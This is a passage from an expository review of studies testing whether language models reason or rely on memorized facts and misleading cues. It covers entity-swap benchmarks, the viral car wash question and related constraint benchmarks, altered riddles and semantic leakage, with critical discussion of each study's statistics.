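McKenna and colleagues conclude that models use names to look up statements they have memorized. GPT-3.5's other scores support this. Its precision, the share of its yes answers that were right, rose slightly from 62.4% with the original names to 68.8% with common ones. Together with its recall, this implies that after the swap it said yes about 46% less often and gave less than half as many wrong yes answers. The original names had therefore made it more likely to say yes whether or not the conclusion followed.

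Recall was lower with common names than with rare ones, and this result is harder to interpret. McKenna and colleagues suggest that the more text about an entity a model was trained on, the worse it is at drawing new inferences about that entity. But the claim that Helsinki exports apples may also conflict with what the model learned about the city, while a claim about Sloterdijk may conflict with nothing it learned. If so, these conflicts lower recall, and a true statement about Helsinki that was new to the model might not have the same effect.

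Memory had a large effect on scores. McKenna and colleagues compared questions where remembering the conclusion would lead a model to the right answer with questions where it would lead to the wrong one. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on the first group and 10.8 on the second. LLaMA fell from 65.5 to 8.1 and PaLM from 79.1 to 31.5. Placeholders narrowed the difference for all three models. LLaMA and PaLM had been trained only to predict text, so later training to follow instructions cannot be the sole cause of the difference.

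### How MemoReason builds an invented text

These models are now several generations old. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer ones, from small open models to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its benchmark has 100 passages about famous subjects such as the Apollo program and Toyota, mostly from the introductions of Wikipedia articles. Each passage has 12 questions, for a total of 1,200.

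The questions are of four types. Extractive questions ask for something the passage states directly, arithmetic questions require a calculation, temporal questions require reasoning about dates or durations, and inference questions require other kinds of reasoning. Each passage has three questions of each type: one whose answer changes when the entities change, one whose answer stays the same, and one that the model should decline to answer because the passage does not contain the answer.

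To make an invented version, Tighidet and colleagues turned each passage into a template that marks every name, number and date. They also wrote rules for each template. For example, if 14 casualties consist of nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must add up too. Events stay in the same order, and numbers stay near their original values to avoid implausible ages such as 800. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed new names, and the researchers checked Wikipedia and the web to make sure the names did not already exist. A solver chose numbers that satisfied the rules.

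Claude Opus 4.6 also drafted the templates, rules and questions. Fifteen people reviewed them and corrected almost half of the question-answer pairs. They also reworded some descriptions that would have identified the original subject even without the name, such as "the greatest sprinter". The fully invented texts therefore mainly test how models handle unfamiliar entities, because little in them conflicts with what the model learned in training.

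Each template produced ten invented versions, for a total of 12,000 question-answer pairs. The models were instructed to use only the document, and to say that the answer could not be determined if the document did not provide it. One question was how many years passed between the liberation of an invented place, Velanthor, and the founding of an invented council. The document gives the years as 1938 and 1949, so the answer is 11. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answered 9.

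### Lower scores with invented entities

The table shows each model's accuracy on all questions and the change in its accuracy on reasoning questions whose answers depend on the entities. Reasoning questions are the arithmetic, temporal and inference questions.

| Model | Real texts, % | Invented texts, % | Change on reasoning questions, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67 | 92.30 | −7.8 |
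| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.67 | 90.28 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.75 | 88.80 | −6.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.75 | 87.65 | −7.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.08 | 86.34 | −6.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it | 87.25 | 85.91 | −6.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.92 | 75.61 | −8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 78.25 | 76.88 | −6.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 69.25 | 66.42 | −7.8 |

All nine models did worse on the invented versions of these reasoning questions than on the real ones, by 6.5 to 8.1 points, and each drop was statistically significant. For a strong model, this is a large increase in errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 325 of the 3,000 invented versions, or about 11%, and its drop of 7.8 points implies that it failed only about 3% of the real ones.

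The largest drop was 15.7 points, for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on inference questions. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.5 to 24.8 points. Eight of the nine models dropped most on inference questions. Tighidet and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and date problems follow a few standard patterns that appear often in training, while inference questions vary more.

The drop also occurs on extractive questions, where a model only has to find the answer in the passage. On those whose answers change, GPT-OSS-120B lost 7.8 points and GPT-OSS-20B lost 7.0, almost the same as on reasoning questions. So at least part of the difficulty may be keeping track of unfamiliar names or repeating them correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost less, 3.1 points, and the loss was not statistically significant, so the explanation may differ between models.

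The effect was also weaker on reasoning questions whose answers stay the same. Changes ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5, and only three models did significantly worse. Tighidet and colleagues used such questions to compare the effects of names and values in three models. Changing only the names cost OLMo-3-7B-Instruct 3.8 points, and changing only the numbers and dates lowered Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score by 4.5 points. Neither change alone had a significant effect on OLMo-3-7B-Think. So familiarity with a single kind of entity doesn't explain the results.

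Mistakes in the invented texts could also contribute. If a passage is slightly incoherent, or lacks a rule that should have tied two numbers together, a model may fail for reasons unrelated to memory. Such mistakes would matter most when the answer has to be worked out again for each version, which is where scores dropped most. They might also explain why models of very different strength lost similar amounts. Reviewers did check for faults, and one audit corrected 15 problematic questions, about 1.4% of the set at the time. Comparing people's scores on real and invented versions, as Longpre and colleagues did on a small scale, would show how much difficulty the remaining mistakes add.

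The difference between real and invented texts persisted when two models answered with more randomness. It also persisted with written reasoning or greater reasoning effort. In OLMo-3-7B-Think, documents whose names occurred more often in training data did not show clearly larger drops.

### Texts with only some entities changed

Tighidet and colleagues also tested texts in which they changed only some of the entities, from 10% to 90%. A partly changed passage about Apollo might keep the name of the program but change the date of a launch. The passage would then contain unfamiliar entities as well as claims about familiar ones that contradict what the model has memorized. If contradictions lower accuracy much more than unfamiliar entities do, accuracy should be lowest in these mixed texts and rise again when every entity is invented.

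Accuracy followed this pattern only slightly. In six of the seven models tested, it was lowest with 50% to 80% of the entities changed, then rose by 0.42 to 0.87 points in the fully invented texts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 95.67% on the real texts, 91.88% with 80% of the entities changed and 92.30% with all of them changed. The seventh model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, recovered by only 0.07 points. Tighidet and colleagues say that these differences do not establish a statistically significant recovery. Most of the loss also occurs when every entity is invented, so contradiction adds at most a little in this test.

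### How often the original answer returns

Tighidet and colleagues tested the idea that models skip the reasoning and recall a stored answer, which they call the Strong Parametric Shortcut Hypothesis. A model that did this would ignore the changed passage and give the answer that was correct for the original. They checked how often models' wrong answers on the invented texts matched the original answers. They report that this happened in only 1.0% to 3.2% of failures on reasoning questions, depending on the model.

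The published rates probably understate the share of failures that were copies. On extractive questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has 41 failures and a published rate of 1.0%, but one copy among 41 failures would be 2.4%. In a related test, Tighidet and colleagues calculated the rate for each question and then averaged over all questions, counting those without failures as zero. This method lowers the rate most for models that seldom fail, and the main results are consistent with it. If the main results were calculated this way, between about 2% and 19% of Claude's 325 failures on reasoning questions could have been copies, compared with the published rate of 2.0%. The upper limit is lower for the other eight models, so copying would still account for less than a fifth of the failures in every model.

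The low rate is good evidence against copying as the main cause of failure, but it is not surprising, because a fully invented text contains no familiar name to prompt the original answer. The related test addresses this problem by keeping the real names and changing only the numbers and dates. The rate was still only 1.95% to 3.22% in the four models tested.

That second test is the part of MemoReason most similar to the 2021 work by Longpre and colleagues. Copies count as failures, so their share of all answers cannot exceed their share of failed ones, which puts it at about 3% at most. T5 had returned to the original answer up to 20% of the time after training on Natural Questions, and up to 75% after training on NewsQA. The newer models are much larger and were explicitly told to use only the document, while T5 was tested on many questions from its own training set. Frequent copying is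 therefore not inevitable, but the comparison does not show which of these differences prevented it.

Recall could still help models on the real texts. When a model works out an answer from a passage about Apollo, it may choose one of two readings because that reading agrees with what it remembers. It would lose that help with invented entities, so its accuracy would fall even if it never copied an answer. The low copying rate with real names makes it less likely that models answer many questions from memory alone, but it doesn't show that they reason without help from memory.

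The test also misses associations that affect only one step. Suppose a company was founded in 1937 and merged with another in 1950, and a changed passage moves these events to 1941 and 1957. The correct number of years between them changes from 13 to 16. A model that uses the memorized date 1937 but takes 1957 from the passage will answer 20. The test does not count this as use of a memorized fact, because 20 does not match the original answer. Checking wrong answers against such mixtures of old and new facts would detect some of these errors.

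### Names in arithmetic problems

In MemoReason, a real name may lead a model to recall facts. Names in school arithmetic problems usually carry no such information, since the answer is the same whether Oliver or someone else picks the kiwis. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from the popular test GSM8K into templates and made 50 versions of each. They compared changing only names (including places, foods and currencies), only numbers, and both.

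Changing only names had the smallest effect, with average accuracy staying close to the score on the original GSM8K problems. Changing numbers lowered accuracy more, and changing both lowered it most in almost all models. Mirzadeh and colleagues read this as a sign that the models match patterns instead of reasoning. Memorized answers could produce the same result, because the original answer is still right after a name changes but usually wrong after a number changes. Mirzadeh and colleagues also suggest that some GSM8K problems had leaked into training data, since most of the 25 models did better on the original problems than on typical new versions.

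They also found it striking that accuracy varied between sets of problems that differed only in their names. But chance alone would cause some variation. Each set has 100 problems, so a model with an independent 80% chance of solving each one would have a standard deviation of four points between sets, and its best and worst scores across 50 sets would typically be about 18 points apart. When both names and numbers changed, the gap was a little over 12 points for Gemma2-9B and around 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. The spread alone is therefore weak evidence that particular names affect the answers. The drop in average accuracy when the numbers changed is more informative.

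### Famous puzzles and famous people

A better way to detect the effect of a name is to compare the two versions of each question directly. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, do this for logic problems. They say that a model has token bias if changing words that don't affect the logic shifts its answers in a predictable direction. In their notation, n₁₂ is the number of pairs in which the model gets the original question right and the changed one wrong, and n₂₁ is the number in which the reverse happens. If the words make no difference, the two should be about equal. The test statistic is

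z = (n₂₁ − n₁₂) / √(n₂₁ + n₁₂).

For example, if 20 pairs go from right to wrong and eight go from wrong to right, z is −12/√28, or about −2.3. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 5% of the time. The test ignores pairs with the same result in both versions, so it can detect whether a change has an effect but doesn't measure the size of that effect relative to all the questions.

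One of the problems is a well-known puzzle about finding the fastest of 25 horses when only five can race at a time. Jiang and colleagues predicted that models would do worse if the horses were replaced with other animals, such as bunnies. GPT-4 and Claude did significantly worse when other animals replaced the horses and when the numbers changed too. The word "horses" may have helped them recall a published solution.

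A name can also suggest the wrong answer. One question from Jiang and colleagues says that Taylor Swift will go on tour and asks whether it is more likely that her first show is a flop, or that it is a flop but she eventually sells over a million tickets. The second can't be more likely, because it includes the first and adds a condition. But Swift's name is associated with huge ticket sales, which may lead models to choose the second option. Jiang and colleagues therefore predicted that models would do better if "Lauren" replaced "Taylor Swift". Predicting both improvements and declines is useful because, if both occur, it is harder to argue that any change of wording simply confuses models.

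The paper's subtitle says that language models "are not yet genuine reasoners", which is a stronger conclusion than the test can support. The test rejects only the hypothesis that wording has no effect, so a model could fail it by relying on a familiar word in a few problems, even if it reasoned properly through most of them. MemoReason's results are consistent with this possibility, since the strongest models still answered about nine in ten of the changed reasoning questions correctly.

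### Two names for the same drug

A swap can also leave every fact in the question unchanged. Tylenol is a brand name for acetaminophen, so a medical question should have the same answer whichever name it uses. Patients often know only the brand name. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) had physicians match brand names to generic ones, then swapped the names in questions from two medical tests, MedQA and MedMCQA. The resulting dataset, RABBITS, covers 550 common drugs, according to *When helpfulness backfires*, a later study that used it.

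Accuracy fell by 1% to 10%. The swap introduces no contradiction, and the new name belongs to a real drug that may well appear in the model's training data. Accuracy may have fallen because the model learned facts about a drug under one name and doesn't always connect them with the other. This would resemble the ShadowBench results, where models could often answer a question about an obscure person when it named the person but not when it described them.

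Gallifant and colleagues note that the drop could also come from memorization, because widely used training datasets contain questions from these tests. A model that has memorized a question with one drug name may answer it wrongly with the other. In that case, the original scores were too high, and the drop is weak evidence of how well the model would answer a patient who writes "Tylenol". Asking new questions under both names would help separate these explanations, because a model could not have memorized either version.

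## Questions in which a keyword points to the wrong answer

Entity swaps test whether familiar names help a model. Researchers can also test for shortcuts with questions in which an obvious cue suggests one answer but an unstated requirement rules it out. A model that follows the cue will get the question wrong. Because a model may get it right for some reason other than noticing the requirement, the better tests check for that possibility.

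### The car wash question

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 meters away and asked whether he should walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk (Jo, 2026, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*). The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The question doesn't state this requirement, and the short distance suggests walking.

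Four days after the post, Wunderlich published a larger test, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On the first attempt, 42 chose walking. Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times. Five models (Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three versions of Gemini) were right every time, 33 were never right, and 15 gave both answers. These five are unlikely to have learned the answer from the post, because it was so recent.

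The wrong answers Wunderlich describes say that 50 meters is a short distance and that walking saves fuel and is better for the environment. Jo changed the distance to 100 meters and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times, and it recommended walking every time. Jo also tested the model with several longer prompts and sorted all the failures. About 70% treated the question as one about distance, and about 20% added reasons such as saving fuel. In the remaining 10%, the model mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking.

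When Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected itself in 19 of the 20 conversations. It could evidently work out that the car had to be at the car wash, although the follow-up question was a very strong hint.

Some right answers weren't based on the car's location either. On the first attempt, Perplexity's Sonar and Sonar Pro recommended driving, arguing that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking would pollute more than a 50-meter drive. In all ten repeats, Sonar made the same argument but concluded that the user should walk.

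### Would people give the same answer?

A common response to the test was that people would fail it too. Wunderlich therefore had Rapidata, a company that collects human feedback, ask 10,000 people the same question with the same two options, and 71.5% chose driving. By Wunderlich's own figures, seven of the 53 models did better than this, so people beat 46 models rather than the 48 he reports.

Ten attempts are also too few for a close comparison. A model that chose driving 71.5% of the time would get at least eight out of ten right in about 42% of such tests, so the two models that scored eight may be no more reliable than people.

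Wunderlich published the test on the website of Opper, a company with an interest in the result. Opper sells access to language models and tools for improving their answers, and the page recommends giving models more context, which Opper's tools do. Opper offers the data from every run for download, so others can check the counts.

A stronger objection is that the question is ambiguous. People rarely ask whether to walk or drive when only one would work, so a listener may assume that both would, perhaps because the car is already at the car wash. Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to walk to the car wash and then drive the car through it, which Wunderlich mocks, fits this reading. Wunderlich replies that the car is at home, but the question does not say where it is.

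The human result cannot settle this, because the 28.5% who chose walking may have understood the question differently or pressed a button without thinking. But a different reading probably explains few of the models' errors, since most of the wrong answers are about distance and fuel and leave out where the car is. A fairer test would use questions on which people have already agreed.

### How distance changes the answer

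In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who are not the team that built EUREQA, studied the car wash question in detail and wrote hundreds of similar questions. They posted the first version of the paper in March 2026 and have since revised it heavily, adding new data from July. Some of the first version's main claims no longer appear in the revised version.

Their first experiment used seven open models, whose output probabilities they could read directly. They placed the word "Final:" at the start of the model's reply and compared the probabilities of the two possible next words:

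s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE).

A positive score means that the model gives walking a higher probability than driving. At a score of 4.9, walking is about 134 times as probable. Li, Zhang and colleagues calculated the score for 14 distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where the right answer does depend on distance.

A model that ignored the purpose of the trip would produce the same curve for both destinations. A model that fully applied the constraint that the car must be at the car wash would favor driving there at every distance, and its curve would be flat. The table shows the scores at 10 meters and the shortest distance at which each model favored driving.

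| Model | Score at 10 m, car wash | Score at 10 m, coffee shop | Favors driving from, car wash | Favors driving from, coffee shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.8 | 26.7 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 13.8 | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.8 | 17.8 | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.9 | 8.4 | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.4 | 6.1 | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.7 | 4.6 | 3 km | never |
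| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | 0.9 | 10 m | 500 m |

In all seven models, the curve for the car wash falls with distance, much like the curve for the coffee shop, but it is lower, which means the models lean more toward driving. So the models take some account of the purpose of the trip, but in six of them the purpose has too little effect to change the answer at short distances. Li, Zhang and colleagues found similar curves when the errand was to fill up a car or replace a flat tire.

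The error is that six of the models favor walking when the car wash is close. A sloping curve alone is not an error. There are two reasons to drive at 100 kilometers, so a model may reasonably be more confident about driving than at 100 meters. A model that was unsure whether the car was already at the car wash would also produce a slope.

The method also measures the answer a model would give before writing any reasoning. This may affect the result. GPT-OSS-120B favored driving in all six wordings of the 100-meter question but chose it in only one of Wunderlich's ten runs, where it had to give a reason. The two tests also used different wordings and distances, so it is unclear why the results differed.

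### A ratio that depends on the replacement

The first version of *The Model Says Walk* stressed that the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence on the answer as the goal of washing the car. To get this ratio, Li, Zhang and colleagues replaced either the phrase about the distance or the phrase about the goal, and measured how much the score changed each time.

The revision treats the ratio only as a rough ranking, because it depends heavily on how each phrase is replaced. Using phrases with the opposite implication gave ratios from 4.2 to 38.2 across the seven models. Here "100km away" replaced "100m away", which is an extreme change, and "buy a coffee" replaced the goal of washing the car. Blanking out each phrase gave ratios from 1.3 to 37.1, and using a vaguer phrase gave ratios from 0.5 to 18.7. A ratio below 1 means that the goal mattered more than the distance, but in most cases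 the distance mattered more.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also withdrew a result about keywords. They had asked six of the models where to get a tire repaired, and described a nearby business in terms increasingly related to cars, from "a small convenience store" to a gas station with a car care center. The models increasingly favored that business as the description changed, and in the first version of the paper the researchers counted this as another case of a cue overriding a constraint. In the revision they draw no conclusion from it, because a gas station with a car care center may well repair tires.

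Cues did not always determine the models' answers in these further tests. When a cheaper business could not provide the service, five of the six models still chose the right business at every price. When the task was to get a heavy purchase home, four of the six chose correctly at every distance.

### Five hundred questions

The Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), which Li, Zhang and colleagues built for their second experiment, has 500 prompts about everyday decisions. The misleading cue may be that an option is close, fast or cheap, or that its name sounds right. In 142 of the prompts, an unstated constraint rules that option out. The researchers tested 14 models on every prompt, ten times per model. On those 142 prompts, the models averaged 84.2% correct, ranging from 70.6% for GPT-OSS-120B to 93.5% for Kimi K2.5. The table breaks this average down by type of constraint.

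| Type of constraint | Example | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| An object must be present | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5 |
| The method cannot do the job | A person cannot carry a sofa on foot | 91.0 |
| A precondition does not hold | A car with a flat tire cannot be driven | 93.3 |
| The business does not offer the service | A gas station may not repair tires | 83.9 |
| A step or opening time is wrong | The store is already closed | 81.7 |

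Models therefore take most unstated constraints into account, but the viral question belongs to the type they answer least accurately. Accuracy on that type ranged from 29.4% for Llama 4 Scout to 91.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The first version reported worse results, with no model exceeding 75%. It counted a prompt as correct only if all ten answers were right, and it included prompts that had no active constraint. The revision warns that the resulting total does not measure how well models resist misleading cues.

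In the first version, stronger cues also did not reliably lower accuracy. The revision compares 19 scenarios that each have a strong, a medium and a weak cue. Accuracy rises from 70.0% with the strong cue to 76.1% with the medium cue and 84.3% with the weak one. This supports the idea that the cue causes errors, but it does not show that models apply the constraint better when the cue is weak. In the car wash scenario, the weak cue is a distance of about two miles, and a model that ignored the constraint would also recommend driving that far.

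HOB also includes 141 prompts in which the constraint no longer applies. In one, the user only wants to collect a gift card from the car wash and can walk there. The models averaged 73.9% accuracy on these prompts, lower than on the 142 prompts with a constraint. Some of their correct answers about dirty cars may therefore reflect a general tendency to recommend driving.

These rewritten prompts measure that preference poorly because they change much more than the constraint. They differ from the originals by ten words on average, and by up to 23. In addition, another language model graded the answers, and human graders agreed with it less often on these prompts than on the others.

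### Pairs that differ in one fact

For their third experiment, Li, Zhang and colleagues wrote a new set of 100 scenarios, called CORE-100. Each scenario has a version in which the constraint applies and a version in which it does not, and the two differ in length by at most two words. For example, one version might ask how to get home from a nearby shop with a sofa, and the other how to get home with a cushion. The model chooses between two actions, so no grader has to interpret its answer.

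Before testing the models, Li, Zhang and colleagues had trained annotators answer every question. They kept a scenario only if at least four of five annotators preferred the intended action in each version. Two others checked that only the intended fact had changed. These checks make it unlikely that the questions are ambiguous, at least to readers like the annotators.

Let pA be the share of answers in which a model chooses the more demanding action, such as driving, when the constraint applies. Let pR be the share in which it chooses that same action when the constraint is absent. Selectivity is the difference:

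S = pA − pR.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions. The model is right in a share pA of answers when the constraint applies and in a share 1 − pR when it does not, so balanced accuracy is

(pA + 1 − pR) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2.

A model that always recommended driving would have pA = 1 and pR = 1. It would correctly answer every question with a constraint, but its selectivity would be 0 and its balanced accuracy 50%, the same as guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 has pA = 1.00 and pR = 0.18, which gives it a selectivity of 0.82 and a balanced accuracy of 91%.

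The table gives the results for all ten models. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested them in July 2026 with seven answers to each question. The last column shows pA for the 16 scenarios in which an object must be present.

| | pA | pR | Selectivity | pA, object must be present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 0.96 |
| Human annotators | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 | 0.85 |
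| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 0.28 |

### When a right answer reflects caution

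Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, but in 19 of the 100 scenarios it usually chose the demanding action in both versions. Its correct answers there are no evidence that its choice depended on the fact that changed, since it may tend to choose the more cautious option. Opus ranks fourth on selectivity, though it would rank first if only the questions with a constraint were scored.

The two kinds of error are not equally serious. Someone who walks to the car wash cannot wash the car, but someone who drives to collect a gift card has only wasted a little fuel. Recommending the car is therefore a sensible precaution when a model is unsure what the user needs. In the versions without a constraint, the annotators' choices are also only preferences, and driving would usually work too. So a high pR is a sign that a model doesn't distinguish the two situations, but it doesn't always mean its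 advice is bad.

The annotators' selectivity of 0.867 comes from the same ratings that Li, Zhang and colleagues used to choose the scenarios, which excluded questions that divided the annotators. New annotators would probably score lower. DeepSeek V4 Pro already scores slightly higher than the original annotators, and several other models may be close to ordinary human performance. Four models noticed constraints more often than the annotators did, but all ten also applied constraints more often than the annotators did where those constraints were absent.

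The ten models still did worst on questions with presence constraints, where an object had to be present. Their average pA was 0.73 on these questions and at least 0.92 on every other type. When a user wanted new tires put on a car at a shop across the street, the models recommended driving 46% of the time on average. Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every presence question right. But the car wash question was famous by July 2026, and some models may have learned from discussions of it.

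Li, Zhang and colleagues also tried stating the constraint, for example that the couch is too heavy to carry, and compared this with adding an uninformative clause of similar length. Relative to that clause, stating the constraint helped most in the three models that had missed constraints most often. It raised pA by 0.16 in Llama 4 Scout, 0.12 in GPT-OSS-120B and 0.11 in Qwen3-32B, while no other model gained more than 0.07. The uninformative clause had almost no effect, so the gains came from the content of the added text. These models can apply a constraint when it is stated, so at least some of their errors come from failing to infer it.

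### Impossible requests full of numbers

One of the two options in the car wash question works, but *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 requests in which nothing the user proposes can work. The requests also include numbers that could prompt a calculation. A user might want to carry water with a slotted spoon, fuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station, prevent yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today, or pay with a photograph of banknotes. To pass, a model has to identify the problem and refuse to produce a plan or figure that ignores it. The paper uses the term "salience bias" for following the prominent details and overlooking the problem.

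The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5%, eight models scored below 30%, and MiniMax-M2.7 was last with 8.8%. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, so later models may score differently.

While building SaliTrap, Wu and colleagues had a strong model attempt each request, kept the requests it failed, and rewrote those it passed to hide the problem better. The low scores therefore do not mean that models fail half of all such requests, and Wu and colleagues say that the benchmark does not estimate how often these failures happen in everyday use. It can still help to compare models, although a model similar to the one used for selection could be at a disadvantage.

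SaliTrap also doesn't pair its impossible requests with possible ones, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score, just as a model that always recommended driving would get every constraint question in CORE-100 right. Adding a possible version of each request, such as one with an ordinary spoon or a petrol car, would show whether a model objects only when it should.

The models failed more often on requests with more numerical details. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the numbers distract the models. However, requests with more numbers may also be longer or more complicated, so adding numbers to the same request would be a more direct test.

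Models sometimes noticed the problem and still did what the user asked. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied in 86.2% of cases after recognizing the problem, but this rate excludes refusals. Their other figures imply that GLM-5.1 noticed the problem and refused in 27.1% of its responses, noticed but complied in 44.0%, and noticed only after starting the calculation in about 7%. Including the refusals lowers its compliance rate after noticing the problem to about 56%, and lowers Claude Opus 4.7's from 53.1% to about 17%.

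To test whether the models had the necessary knowledge, Wu and colleagues returned to cases in which four models had noticed the problem but complied anyway. When asked for the relevant fact without the surrounding task, the models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. This shows that they could recall the fact in those cases, but they had already mentioned the problem the first time. The retest did not include cases in which a model never mentioned the problem, where it is less clear whether the model knew the fact.

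### Familiar riddles with a new answer

The wording of a famous puzzle can also be a cue. Jiang and colleagues replaced the horses in a well-known problem with other animals, which left the method of solving it unchanged. Other researchers alter a puzzle so that the well-known answer becomes wrong, which makes it easier to tell when a model is repeating what it has memorized.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on logic puzzles. The models solved the original puzzles almost perfectly but did significantly worse than people on altered ones. They often repeated a memorized solution or gave an explanation that no longer fitted the puzzle. The lower accuracy alone could mean that the altered puzzles were harder, but answering one with the original puzzle's solution shows that the answer came from the original.

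*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) measures memorization directly by giving nine models the beginning of each riddle and checking how closely their completions match the original. All nine reproduced almost word for word a riddle about something that speaks without a mouth and hears without ears (an echo). There were other riddles that no model could complete, so the paper could compare riddles that a model had memorized with riddles that it had not.

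The better a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. With each increase of one standard deviation in recall, the odds of a correct answer were 1.43 times as high on the original and 0.76 times as high on the altered version. A model that would otherwise have had a 50% chance of answering correctly would have about a 59% chance on the original and 43% on the altered version.

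Memorization had opposite effects on accuracy for the two versions, which suggests that models were retrieving the stored answer. If memorization were only a sign of a stronger model or an easier riddle, it should have raised accuracy on both. But the study did not control which riddles the models had memorized, and altered versions of famous riddles may be harder for some other reason.

*The Riddle Riddle* also reports that models that could reproduce more riddles answered the originals more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.88. This correlation is weaker evidence of retrieval, because a larger model may be better at both memorizing text and reasoning.

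### Words and symbols with new meanings

Some tests include an explicit instruction to ignore a symbol's usual meaning. In Boolean algebra, which calculates with the values 0 and 1, AB normally means "A and B", while A+B means "A or B". *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) describes prompts that redefine AB as A+B. If A is 1 and B is 0, this makes AB 1 instead of the usual 0. Models often kept the usual meaning, so their derivations were consistent but wrong under the prompt's definition.

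Other questions in the same study are less convincing. One asks for the output of a D flip-flop (a circuit that stores one bit) after a clock signal, without specifying which edge of the signal triggers the circuit. Three models gave the standard answer, that the output equals the input. The study counts these answers as wrong because the models did not point out the missing detail. Many engineers would make the same assumption, and nothing in the question contradicts it.

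*Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) disguises a simple sum as an ordinary question. The prompt first asks the model to perform a calculation and gives a word or punctuation mark for each digit and operator. For example, "what" stands for 3, "is" for 4 and "France" for the plus sign. The calculation then reads "what is the capital of France , answer in one word", which decodes to 34825 + 6071, so the correct answer is 40896. A model that answers "Paris" has followed the ordinary meaning of the words.

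The same five sums appeared in every condition, so the arithmetic was equally hard in all four. The symbols were meaningless strings of letters in the first condition and random words in the second. In the third they formed a statement such as "she always brings coffee when visiting her friends", and in the fourth a request like the one about France. De Leeuw and colleagues tested GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1, asking each question ten times.

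In the first three conditions, the models tried to do the sum about 99% of the time. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 always did so, even when the symbols formed a request. Only o1 and R1, which were specially trained to reason before answering, sometimes failed. When o1 failed, it answered the request instead, and this happened only in the fourth condition. R1 failed most often and sometimes gave confused responses, such as stopping without an answer.

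De Leeuw and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may make models rely more on associations. The evidence is thin because it comes from only two reasoning models and two others, and all four are now old. In their test, the meaning of a word sometimes led a model away from an explicit instruction, but usually it did not.

### Concepts that leak into unrelated answers

An association can also influence an answer when the question has no misleading option. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) asked models to continue short texts such as "He likes yellow. He works as a". GPT-4o completed this with "school bus driver". When the man liked koalas, it gave his favorite food as eucalyptus leaves. Gonen and colleagues call this semantic leakage because the meaning of one word leaks into an answer that should not depend on it.

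The test for leakage used 109 prompts and 13 models. Each model answered every prompt and a control version that left out the concept being tested, such as koalas. A separate program then compared the two answers to find which was closer in meaning to the concept. The leak rate is the percentage of cases in which the answer to the full prompt was closer, with ties counting as half, so without leakage it should be 50%. GPT-4o's rate was between 70% and 85%, depending on how the program measured similarity, and all 13 models were clearly above 50%.

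Leakage occurred even when words were used figuratively. When a prompt said that a woman got cold feet before speaking and then began a sentence about an injury, GPT-4 completed the sentence with her ankle. Llama models trained to follow instructions generally leaked more than versions trained only to predict text.

The leak rate measures how often an answer moves toward the concept but not how far, so a slight change counts as much as a large one, such as the answer "eucalyptus leaves". These prompts also have no correct answer. A person continuing "He likes yellow" might think of a school bus too, because writers usually mention a detail for a reason.

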